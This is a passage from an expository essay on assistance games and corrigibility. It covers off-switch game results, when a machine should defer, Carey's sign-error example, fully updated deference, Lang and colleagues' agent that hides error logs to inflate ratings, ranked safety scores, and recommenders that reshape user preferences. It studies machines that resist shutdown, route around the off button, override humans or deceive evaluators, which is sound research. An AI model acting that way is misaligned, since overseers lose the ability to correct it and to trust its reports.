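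Rob may get the wrong answer from Alice. A noisy line could turn a yes into a no, or she might lie about what she wants, even to herself. If the answer is wrong with probability e, whether or not she wants the hotel, asking is worth 18 − 26e to the unsure Rob and 40.5 − 41e to the confident one.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Unsure Rob asks (booking is worth 10) | Confident Rob asks (booking is worth 40) |
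|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

The confident Rob should stop asking once the chance of error, e, exceeds about 1.2%, but the unsure Rob should keep asking until e reaches about 31%. For any e above zero, a confident enough Rob should book without asking.

Good's theorem still holds here, because it gives a machine a reason to listen to people but not to obey them. At a 2% error rate, a Rob that could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself would book whatever she said, so it would get 40, the same as by booking at once. Deferring is worth only 39.7 because it commits Rob to obeying an answer it would rather ignore.

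How much this matters depends on the kind of error. The 1.2% figure assumes that Alice is as likely to turn down a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If instead she always gets it wrong when the hotel's value is within 1 unit of zero, and never otherwise, her error rate is 2%, but asking is still worth 40.49. Rob could mishear her whatever the hotel is worth, but he can ask again. If he has a 2% chance of mishearing each time, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 0.12%, as long as the errors are independent. Repeating the question does not help if Alice is deceiving herself.

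### From the right objective to the right prior

If Rob has good reason to think that Alice's answer is wrong, perhaps it should ignore her, as the car should ignore the toddler. Neth accepts that this is rational from Rob's point of view, and that it looks acceptable from outside if Rob's prior is reasonable. So if answers can mislead, whether Rob lets people stop it depends on its prior over their preferences. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right objective, and Neth thinks the right prior is probably just as hard to write down.

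In Neth's more worrying example, adapted from Russell, a machine has a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would approve, and thinks that their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking. Even if machines nearly always defer, one such failure could be irreversible. Neth also sees no good reason to expect these failures to be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

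A defender of assistance games can reply that a well-calibrated machine would rarely be so confident about something as unusual as an orange sky. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the machine's prior, so uncertainty alone would not provide the guarantee. Neth describes a dilemma: little can be proved from weak assumptions about machines, though they cover more machines, and the stronger assumptions that allow interesting proofs may not hold for the machines people build.

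A machine can also defer for reasons other than uncertainty about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a machine repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, and it asks because it has learned that asking is rewarded. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over every task, so that no gain on a task could justify disobeying it. Rob's obedience would then no longer depend on how confident he is about the hotel. But if absolute priority extends to chances of disobeying, even a one-in-a-billion reduction in that chance outweighs any amount of useful work, and the machine might spend all its time making sure that it could receive the instruction.

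## Whether a more capable assistant is always a better one

An assistant that defers may still be of little use. Russell's second claim is that people in an assistance game do better with a more capable machine. In conference slides, Russell (2017) described the theorem he hoped for. Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that a robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. That would show that the robot helps the human, but not that a more capable robot would help more. A short argument establishes this stronger claim, if we grant its premises.

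### Why extra capability cannot hurt

A machine that maximises true utility can't lose by gaining options, because it can still take the old ones. An assistance game has two players, and only the human knows the payoff, so the same reasoning has to be applied to *joint strategies*. A joint strategy specifies what the human does for each set of preferences she might have and what the machine does in response to whatever it might observe.

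Suppose the best joint strategy with the present assistant has an expected payoff of 10. If the assistant gains a new action, sensor or way to send messages, the two players can still carry out the old strategy by not using the addition. The best joint strategy in the new game is therefore worth at least 10.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, use this argument to prove that a wider choice of messages never lowers the best expected payoff. They derive the same result for better information from an earlier theorem about players with common interests. The general argument needs four premises:

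1. *Both players receive the human's true utility.* Otherwise the guarantee covers only a proxy score.
2. *The machine's model is correct.* The machine ranks strategies by its beliefs about the world, the human's preferences and her behaviour. If these are wrong, it may replace the old strategy with a worse one.
3. *The old strategy stays available at its old value.* This fails if a rival reacts to the upgrade, or if the upgrade takes away something the players used to know.
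4. *The players use the best joint strategy.* The argument compares the best strategy before the upgrade with the best one after it, and other strategies may be worse.

An example from Garber and colleagues shows how an apparent upgrade can make the third premise false. A plan is worth 2 if two coins landed differently and −1 if they match. If the human knows only whether the coins match, and the assistant knows nothing, they carry out the plan exactly when the coins differ, for an average value of 1. If instead each of them sees one coin and they can't talk, they know more between them but average at most 0.75, because neither knows whether the coins match.

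The fourth premise is about coordination. Suppose Alice's old assistant took the word "fine" as consent, and this convention was worth 5 to her. An upgraded assistant can also take it as a polite refusal. The payoffs are invented:

| | Alice says "fine" to mean yes | Alice says "fine" to mean no |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant takes it as yes | 5 | 0 |
| Assistant takes it as no | 0 | 3 |

The best joint strategy is still worth 5. But if each expects the other to follow the second convention, neither can gain by switching alone, so they stay at 3. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an *equilibrium*. Extra capability can't lower the value of the best equilibrium, but it can create a worse one.

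A person and an assistant can gain a lot by coordinating well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve assistance games and applies it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human acts so as to teach the robot, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she gets a higher reward as a result. Real people may not find such strategies. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best joint strategy in their game is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other.

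### What the original theorem guarantees

The off-switch game is the simplest case of a machine that never makes a person worse off. If the robot waits and lets a rational human decide, her payoff is never below 0, which is what she would get without the robot.

But the robot strictly prefers waiting only if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U matches the distribution from which U is drawn. Suppose Rob is sure that a hotel is worth between 0 and 100 to Alice, when it is really worth −20. Rob expects a value of 50 whether it books at once or asks first, so it has no reason to prefer asking, and Alice loses 20 if it books.

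Learning requires a similar condition. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the robot's prior gives some probability to the human's true preferences. A robot that rules them out from the start will never learn them, however long it watches the human.

### More options for a person who judges well

An invented example shows how much extra options can add. An assistant finds n options for Alice, each equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1. She takes the best one, or declines them all and gets 0. Her expected payoff is

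1 − (2/(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹).

With one option, she declines half the time and otherwise gets 0.5 on average, so her expected payoff is 0.25. It rises to 0.42 with two options and 0.80 with nine.

These figures assume that Alice judges every option correctly. If she couldn't tell the options apart and picked one at random, she would get 0 on average, however many the assistant found. She can also average less than 0. Suppose one option in ten is a trap that looks to her to be worth 1 but is really worth −1, and the assistant doesn't recognise traps either.

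| Options found | Alice judges correctly | One option in ten is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

A list of nine options contains at least one trap 61% of the time, and Alice always picks a trap when there is one. If the assistant finds five or more options, she would be better off without its help. If she knew about the traps, she could turn down anything that looked perfect, and a longer list would help her again. A wider search therefore helps her only if she or the assistant can reject the additional traps it finds.

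### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared. In their main example, Alice wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, but Alice can't. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

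| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so Alice refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Over all four cases, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best joint strategy is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. When asked, Alice still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but they now also gain the 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Alice is better off when the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though she is rational.

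If the human has all the assistant's information, the assistant can always defer without loss. At the other extreme, an assistant that has all the human's information, including her preferences, never needs to ask. Garber and colleagues show that deference doesn't increase steadily from the second case to the first. In a variant of the game, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

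| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If Alice can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only when the version is 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she should agree on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, where type B code would crash the computer. But refusing on 1.0 also blocks type A code, which is worth 1 there. The assistant can avoid this loss by running type A code without asking, which raises the average payoff to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it still asked every time. Alice is better off when she can see more, but the best assistant then consults her half as often.

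Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant more messages to choose from can also make it defer less. In a version of their example with one payoff raised to break a tie, the assistant observes one of three equally likely facts. When it can't send any messages, it always defers, and the average payoff is 7.5. When it can send either of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of two facts it has observed and handles the third case alone, so it defers only two thirds of the time, but the average payoff rises to 9.9. With three messages, it can always tell her which fact it has observed, so it can always defer again, and the average payoff is 10.4.

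Keeping the assistant ignorant doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their games, an assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. An assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" asks her only when there are few, while one that can tell them apart also asks when there are some. The better-informed assistant defers to her more often and gets a higher payoff.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can reduce deference even if she infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. But the guarantee about payoffs fails for such a person, and learning more may leave her worse off. She may start to refuse a plan because it is bad on average, even though it is good in exactly those cases where the assistant asks.

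### What a robot gains by disobeying

Milli and colleagues study a robot that learns a human's preferences from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. She is more likely to order better actions but sometimes orders a worse one. The *autonomy advantage* is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with obeying every order.

A robot can serve a person better than an obedient robot would only by sometimes disobeying her. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of her preferences, its advantage over an obedient robot is never negative in any round. They also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, its advantage approaches the maximum, and it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best ones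 for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of her preferences.

Suppose Alice orders her assistant, Rob, to book one of two hotels. She picks the one that suits her better 80% of the time, and loses 10 when she picks the other. Before hearing her order, Rob uses her past choices to guess which hotel suits her better, and its mistakes are independent of hers.

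| How often Rob's guess is right | How often it obeys | Average gain over obedience |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 2 |

If Rob's guesses are right 75% of the time, they are weaker evidence than Alice's orders, so Rob should always obey. At 90% accuracy, Rob should follow its own guess, which means overriding Alice 26% of the time. Rob is wrong in nearly a third of those overrides, but Alice still does better overall than if Rob had obeyed.

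Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which a robot should stop deferring to an error-prone human. The robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so a larger β means more errors. The robot should defer exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

If β is 5 and σ is 20, the assistant defers whenever μ lies between −40 and 40. If it learns enough to halve σ, this range shrinks to between −10 and 10.

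Agrawal and colleagues also show that assistants that would each defer alone may not defer when there are several of them. Suppose each of two assistants defers if it expects its action to add no more than 8. Each action is worth 5 on average, but doing both adds a bonus of 10. If one assistant acts, the other expects its own action to add 15, so it acts without asking. The same is true the other way round, so there is an equilibrium in which neither asks. This problem disappears when the value of doing both is the sum of the two separate values.

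### Should people accept less deference?

In all these models, the assistant bypasses people only when it expects them to benefit, but Garber and colleagues point out that a formal payoff may not capture everything people want. For example, Alice may want to make the decisions about her own computer. In the first file game, the assistant runs legacy code without asking half the time. This gains 0.75 on average over all games, or 1.5 each time it doesn't ask. If being asked is worth more than 1.5 to Alice each time, the assistant should always ask. The monotonicity argument still holds, but it applies to a payoff that includes the value of being asked.

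A more serious objection is that deference protects people when the machine's model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has made a mistake that Alice would have caught, and otherwise it gains the same 0.75 by not asking. She should want it to ask if she would lose more than about 74 from the mistake. She loses only 5 from a crashed computer in this game, so she can let the assistant run the code without asking. But she should want a machine to ask before doing something that might permanently turn the sky orange, because she could lose far more. People can't leave this calculation to the machine, because the error may be in the model it would use.

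Milli and colleagues similarly think that robots should, in the long run, decide intelligently when to obey. For now, they think designers should make robots err on the side of obedience, partly because a robot that overlooks something people care about can do worse than an obedient one.

People can sometimes benefit from a more capable assistant and still keep control. If the assistant in the first file game could tell Alice which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and get an average of 2, more than under either strategy without communication. But she would have to take in everything relevant that the assistant knows. The more a machine knows that it can't explain to people in the time available, the more they give up by keeping the final say.

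In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether people should eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. He said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

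It seems reasonable to let a machine defer less to people as it builds up a record of good results, provided they can check its decisions afterwards and reverse them. When a decision is irreversible, people don't have the same chance to learn from a mistake, and the main evidence that bypassing them would benefit them may be the machine's own estimate. That estimate is a poor reason to give up a veto.

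## When the machine's model of human preferences is wrong

A machine's estimate that bypassing people would benefit them is only as reliable as its model of what they want. The off-switch theorems assume that this model is correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification to future work. But a machine can be uncertain among several possible sets of human preferences, all of them wrong. It may then learn as the theory prescribes and still act like a machine with a wrong fixed objective.

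### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an ordinary programming error. An assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the assistant value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ.

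| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, value in the faulty assistant's model | 2 | 54 |

A working assistant follows the human's orders and earns 1.5 on average. The faulty one is just as uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky plan whatever the value of θ, so learning about θ can't change its choice. In 5% of runs the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and people lose 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no run earns more than 2, the overall average must be negative, and the best the human can achieve is −1.05. With these payoffs, people are better off without the assistant once the chance of a sign error exceeds about 6%.

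Suppose the human can also order the assistant to shut down partway through the risky plan, for a payoff of 0. The faulty assistant ignores the order. It assumes that people give the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise choose at random. Shutting down is never best in its model, so it treats the order as a rare mistake.

Carey then hard-codes the assistant to obey shutdown orders, whatever its model implies. The human can now order the safe plan and order a shutdown if the assistant starts the risky one. A working assistant earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

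This works only while the faulty assistant must pass through a stage where the human can stop it. The assistant still ranks the risky plan highest, so it will take any route it finds that avoids that stage, and the loss of 50 will recur.

Carey considers two repairs. Designers could give the assistant a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working assistant would shut down, and people would get nothing from it. Or they could use *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, and give the assistant a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version of this, small differences in reward determine whether the human can still stop the assistant. It leaves the button alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if that would bring a slight gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts for something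 else.

Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they are not evidence of how often such errors occur. But a wrong prior or discount rate could have the same effect. Because people most need a shutdown button when some other part of the system has failed, Carey wants the button to depend on as little of the system as possible. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, would override everything else, and the rest of the system would have some incentive to keep it and none to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game but does not provide one.

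### Preferences the model leaves out

A model can also be wrong because it omits something a person cares about. Suppose Alice can stay at hotels costing $100, $150 or $200, and only the $150 hotel is quiet. She orders Rob to book that one. Rob's model of her preferences includes price but not noise. It allows that she might want to spend as little as possible or as much as possible, but neither preference would lead her to choose the middle hotel. Rob therefore treats her order as a mistake and books one of the others.

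Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its estimate of someone's preferences will follow an order only if some preferences in its model would make that order the best one. In their simulations, the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model, because they had more ways to explain an order, but these robots still eventually gained the full advantage of autonomy. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

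Other errors are less harmful. A robot can misjudge how often a person makes random mistakes and still make the right choices, if it adopts the preferences that make her orders most probable. Someone with strong preferences who is often careless gives the same orders as someone with weaker preferences who is more careful. Confusing the two changes the robot's estimate of how much she cares but not its ranking of her options. A robot that also weighs prior beliefs about her preferences would perform best if its model were right, but misjudging how often she makes mistakes can lead it to choose wrongly.

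Most human errors are systematic. For example, people put off unpleasant tasks and overestimate their willpower. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from a machine's model of it before the inferred preferences become seriously wrong. They found that even very small flaws in the model can cause very large errors in those preferences.

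A robot can sometimes detect that its model is inadequate. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one. If it often could not, the robot went on obeying indefinitely. This improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others. But Carey describes an error that the test would miss. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The model still predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the test, but it then always carries out the action in the bad way. Such a robot would never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

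### Why behaviour fits any preferences

A machine could try to learn people's errors along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

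Suppose Alice pays for a gym membership and never goes. At least four pairs fit:

| What Alice wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To be fit | She overestimates her future willpower |
| To pay for a gym and stay at home | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | She always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | By reflex |

An assistant that accepts the first explanation might help her find an exercise class she enjoys. One that accepts the second would renew her membership, and one that accepts the third would try to bring about the opposite of everything she does. Watching her for longer would not show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine can predict her behaviour perfectly. They also cite a result that if nothing constrains what the reward might be, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it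 does at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this preference favours the wrong ones. Any explanation that fits Alice's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. The explanations in the last three rows of the table contain little more, since a program that lists her actions needs only another line or two to add that she wants to do exactly those things. The explanation in the first row must also include how, when and by how much her willpower fails. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative, because reversing both what Alice wants and how she pursues it adds almost nothing to the program's length.

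Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with evidence that human biases are intricate and variable. They prove the rest of the argument for any reasonable programming language. They do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants or has got wrong, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. One might be that people who say they regret a choice usually mean it. Speech is behaviour too, so without some such assumption a machine has no reason to believe what Alice says about herself. A machine trained on human writing may learn many of these assumptions, but its ability to predict people would not prove that it had learned the right ones.

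### Judging from the log

So far, the person has known what the machine did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback when the person sees only part of the outcome. They regard this kind of learning as a special case of an assistance game. In their main example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log shows nothing, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

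The following values are invented. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. The human's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees a silent log.

| What the agent does | True value | Human's rating, 20% suspicion | Human's rating, 90% suspicion |
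|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

Training on the less suspicious human's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors, and hiding them keeps improving its ratings until her suspicion passes two thirds. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent scores higher by making people overestimate its work. Too much suspicion causes *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message. If the human assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, her feedback teaches it to produce long logs that she would rather not read. Suppose that what the human sees depends only on what happened, and that training produces a policy that gets the best ratings but is not best for her. Lang and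 colleagues prove that this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best for her but does not get the best ratings.

Part of the problem is that standard training assumes the human sees everything. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learning system an exact model of what the human sees and infers from it. In four test cases, the standard method never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because the human's feedback wasn't enough to identify the best behaviour. In that case, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the human's ratings reflect only the average value of the two outcomes. A reward function that puts an enormous value on succeeding with the messages off fits those ratings as well as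 the true one does.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the machine's model of what the human believes causes only a small error in the values the machine infers. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but it covers only mistakes about beliefs. It assumes that the human's choices follow a known formula given those beliefs.

### A machine that has learned all it can

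These errors would matter less if people could switch the machine off when they noticed one. The essay *updated deference* argues that the machine's uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee that they could. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The argument begins with a case in which uncertainty seems to work. A machine thinks people want one of three things, U₁, U₂ or U₃, and that people themselves know which. It starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely. With invented values, its options are:

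| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue U₃ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pursue a mixture | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Shutdown is best because people know what they are aiming for, even though they are less skilled than the machine. If there were more than two possibilities, the machine's guesses would do worse and shutdown would look better still.

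But the table omits the option of avoiding shutdown, finding out whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then pursuing the right one. If learning reduces the payoff by 1, this option is worth 9. The machine resists shutdown even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will know enough later.

If U₂ or U₃ really is what people want, they gain from this resistance, getting 9 instead of 7. If they instead want something the prior excluded, by which pursuing either U₂ or U₃ to the full is worth −100, the machine still resists for the same reason. It cannot tell from what it observes which case it is in. Scott Alexander, a blogger, gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour is. It asks them, hears "red", and goes ahead with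 red paperclips.

Designers might try to make the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by observing them. The essay argues that this would remove the machine's reason to defer. The machine defers because it thinks people's actions reflect the true utility, which means it can also learn from those actions. If it believed that their actions did not reflect the true utility, it would have no reason to think that people would do better without it, and it would act as if it had a fixed objective.

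A comment published with the essay points out that people who shut a machine down would probably build a better one. If the improved version were worth 9.5, shutdown would again be the best option in the table. But the machine would have to expect its successor to serve people better than it could itself, even after it had learned everything available to it. Its programmers believe roughly this when they decide to shut it down, but the essay leaves open how to give a machine the same belief.

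### How good the prior has to be

One reply to the argument is that the problem comes from an error in the prior rather than from deference. If the true utility is among the possibilities the machine considers and its beliefs are accurate, then a machine that refuses to shut down is right to refuse, and people benefit. On this view, mistaken refusals will become rarer as machines become more capable.

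This reply works for mistakes about the world, but the machine's prior and its rule for learning from people determine what it treats as a mistake about preferences. Alexander's machine has made no error by that standard, and more intelligence would only help it find the favourite colour sooner.

Alexander reports that Russell's objections are mostly about the prior. The paperclip story requires a prior that gives zero probability to nearly everything people might want, which no sensible designer would choose. A machine with a broad prior would never become completely certain of something completely wrong. Russell also doubts that "stay on and keep observing" has no drawbacks. If staying on uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, people may object, and an uncertain machine should ask about that too.

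Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops gathering evidence about what people want once more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He mainly claims that, by then, any learning rule anyone now knows how to state would have settled far from what people want. He agrees that a rule for learning preferences is easier to write than the preferences themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce a machine people never needed to stop. But he argues that if the designers had left out one line of code, the machine would prevent them from adding it later.

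Alexander declines to judge between them and says they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's partial answer is that if the prior excludes the true utility but includes one that is 0.1% different, people still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Whether Russell's conclusion holds depends on what "0.1% different" means. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 100 and the machine's version is never wrong by more than 0.1 for any outcome. The outcome it chooses can then be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, because the machine can overrate its choice by 0.1 and underrate the best outcome by 0.1. In this case Russell's conclusion holds to within a factor of two, however capable the machine is. If the two versions differ by 0.1 only on average, the chosen outcome can be far worse.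 They could agree exactly on 999 outcomes in a thousand and disagree by 100 on the last, which the machine rates at 100 and people at 0. A strong machine would choose that outcome, which a weak one would probably never find.

People's choices reveal most about the situations they actually face, so a model learned from behaviour is more likely to be accurate in those situations than in all possible ones. Russell's argument therefore depends on a prior that lets the machine learn a close approximation of people's true utility everywhere, including in futures that nobody has experienced. Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, designers would have to supply some of the assumptions that make the approximation close.

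A more modest defence is that the machine may not finish learning for a long time. It could be useful and deferential for years, and research on human decision-making might improve its prior in the meantime. It might also be safe in the ways that matter most, since even a crude model of people should show that they do not want to die. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that a small change to any one of three assumptions (that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free) can produce a machine that is not *corrigible*, the usual term for one that accepts correction and shutdown. Like the defence above, though, the post suggests that behaviour close to corrigible may prevent the worst outcomes.

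### Ranking deference above the task

Instead of deriving deference from uncertainty, designers could make it a goal in its own right. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate scores. In order of priority, they are:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

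The assistant maximises a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart to keep this order. Suppose the weights are 74, 50, 42, 41 and 1, and that task utility lies between −10 and 10. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval −1, so bypassing the human loses 2 × 74 = 148 points. The most the assistant could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145. So it always waits, however confident it is about what people want. A sign error in its model of the task, like the one in Carey's example, would not change this.

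Unlike the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose, weights also keep the assistant from giving up all useful work to reduce tiny risks of disobedience. A one-in-a-billion reduction in that risk is worth only about 0.00000015 points here, so the assistant would not neglect its task to obtain it. But with weights, the ranking holds only while the task score is bounded. If the task could be worth 1,000 points, the assistant would score higher by bypassing the human.

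Nayebi's guarantee allows for imperfect learning. In a single decision, the chance that the assistant breaks one of the safety rules is at most

(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are safety margins set by the weights. If each margin is 10 and each error 0.01, the limit is 1.5%. The scoring error here is the largest error in any possible situation, so this is the same demand for accuracy everywhere that Russell's argument makes. It may be easier to meet for "did the assistant wait?" than for everything people value, and this is the main attraction of the approach. Over many decisions the guarantee weakens quickly. It acquires a factor that, with a discount factor of 0.9, is about 17 for ten steps and about 340,000 for a hundred.

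Carey's faulty assistant avoided its button by taking another route, and a ranked assistant would do the same if its second score did not count that route as tampering. Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether a modified agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Others would change the goals differently. According to Wilbin's summary, Max Harms thinks that any task goal placed beside corrigibility will work against it, and proposes training machines only to be corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure for changing a given goal so that pursuing it includes accepting updates. Orseau and Armstrong instead changed the learning process so that repeated interruptions do not distort what a machine learns. *The Veto Variable* notes that their guarantee covers only some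 algorithms and holds only in the limit.

It is also unclear exactly what designers should put first. Nayebi's assistant loses points for switching itself off, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that a machine must not cause its own shutdown, because people may want the machine to encourage them to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

An assistant that puts deference first can't help people by overriding them, and the result depends on the person in charge. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An assistant that always defers does harm if its supervisor approves harmful plans, and a disobedient one may do good. To guarantee that people benefit on average from a single decision, Nayebi assumes that shutting down is harmless on average and that the human is *vigilant*, meaning she refuses every plan that,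 given what she knows, is worse than shutting down.

Nayebi's definition of vigilance is demanding because it requires the human to weigh each plan with a correct understanding of how the assistant behaves, including when it stays silent. The truthfulness score penalises false statements but not silence, so an assistant that doesn't mention a failed installation still receives the full score. To be vigilant, the human in Lang and colleagues' example would have to know what a silent log means. She approved of hidden errors because she didn't know this.

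## Preferences that change, conflict or miss what is good for people

A supervisor who knows exactly what her assistant is doing may still approve plans that harm her neighbours or that she will later regret. In the basic theorems on assistance games, one person has fixed preferences, and success depends only on those preferences. A machine can meet all the theorems' conditions and still do harm if it can change what she wants, or if getting what she wants is bad for her or for other people.

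### Machines that change what people want

Suppose Alice's life is worth 5 a month by her present tastes. Her assistant could change her tastes so that her new life would be worth 8 a month by the new tastes but only 1 by the old ones. An assistant rewarded for how satisfied she is at the time gains 3 a month by changing her tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, studied this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model where a machine's actions can change the preferences people use to judge it. In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first is therefore worth −100 to him, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one is worth 100. Showing him nothing is worth 0. A recommender that plans two steps ahead therefore gains nothing by converting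 him, while one that plans three steps ahead gains 100.

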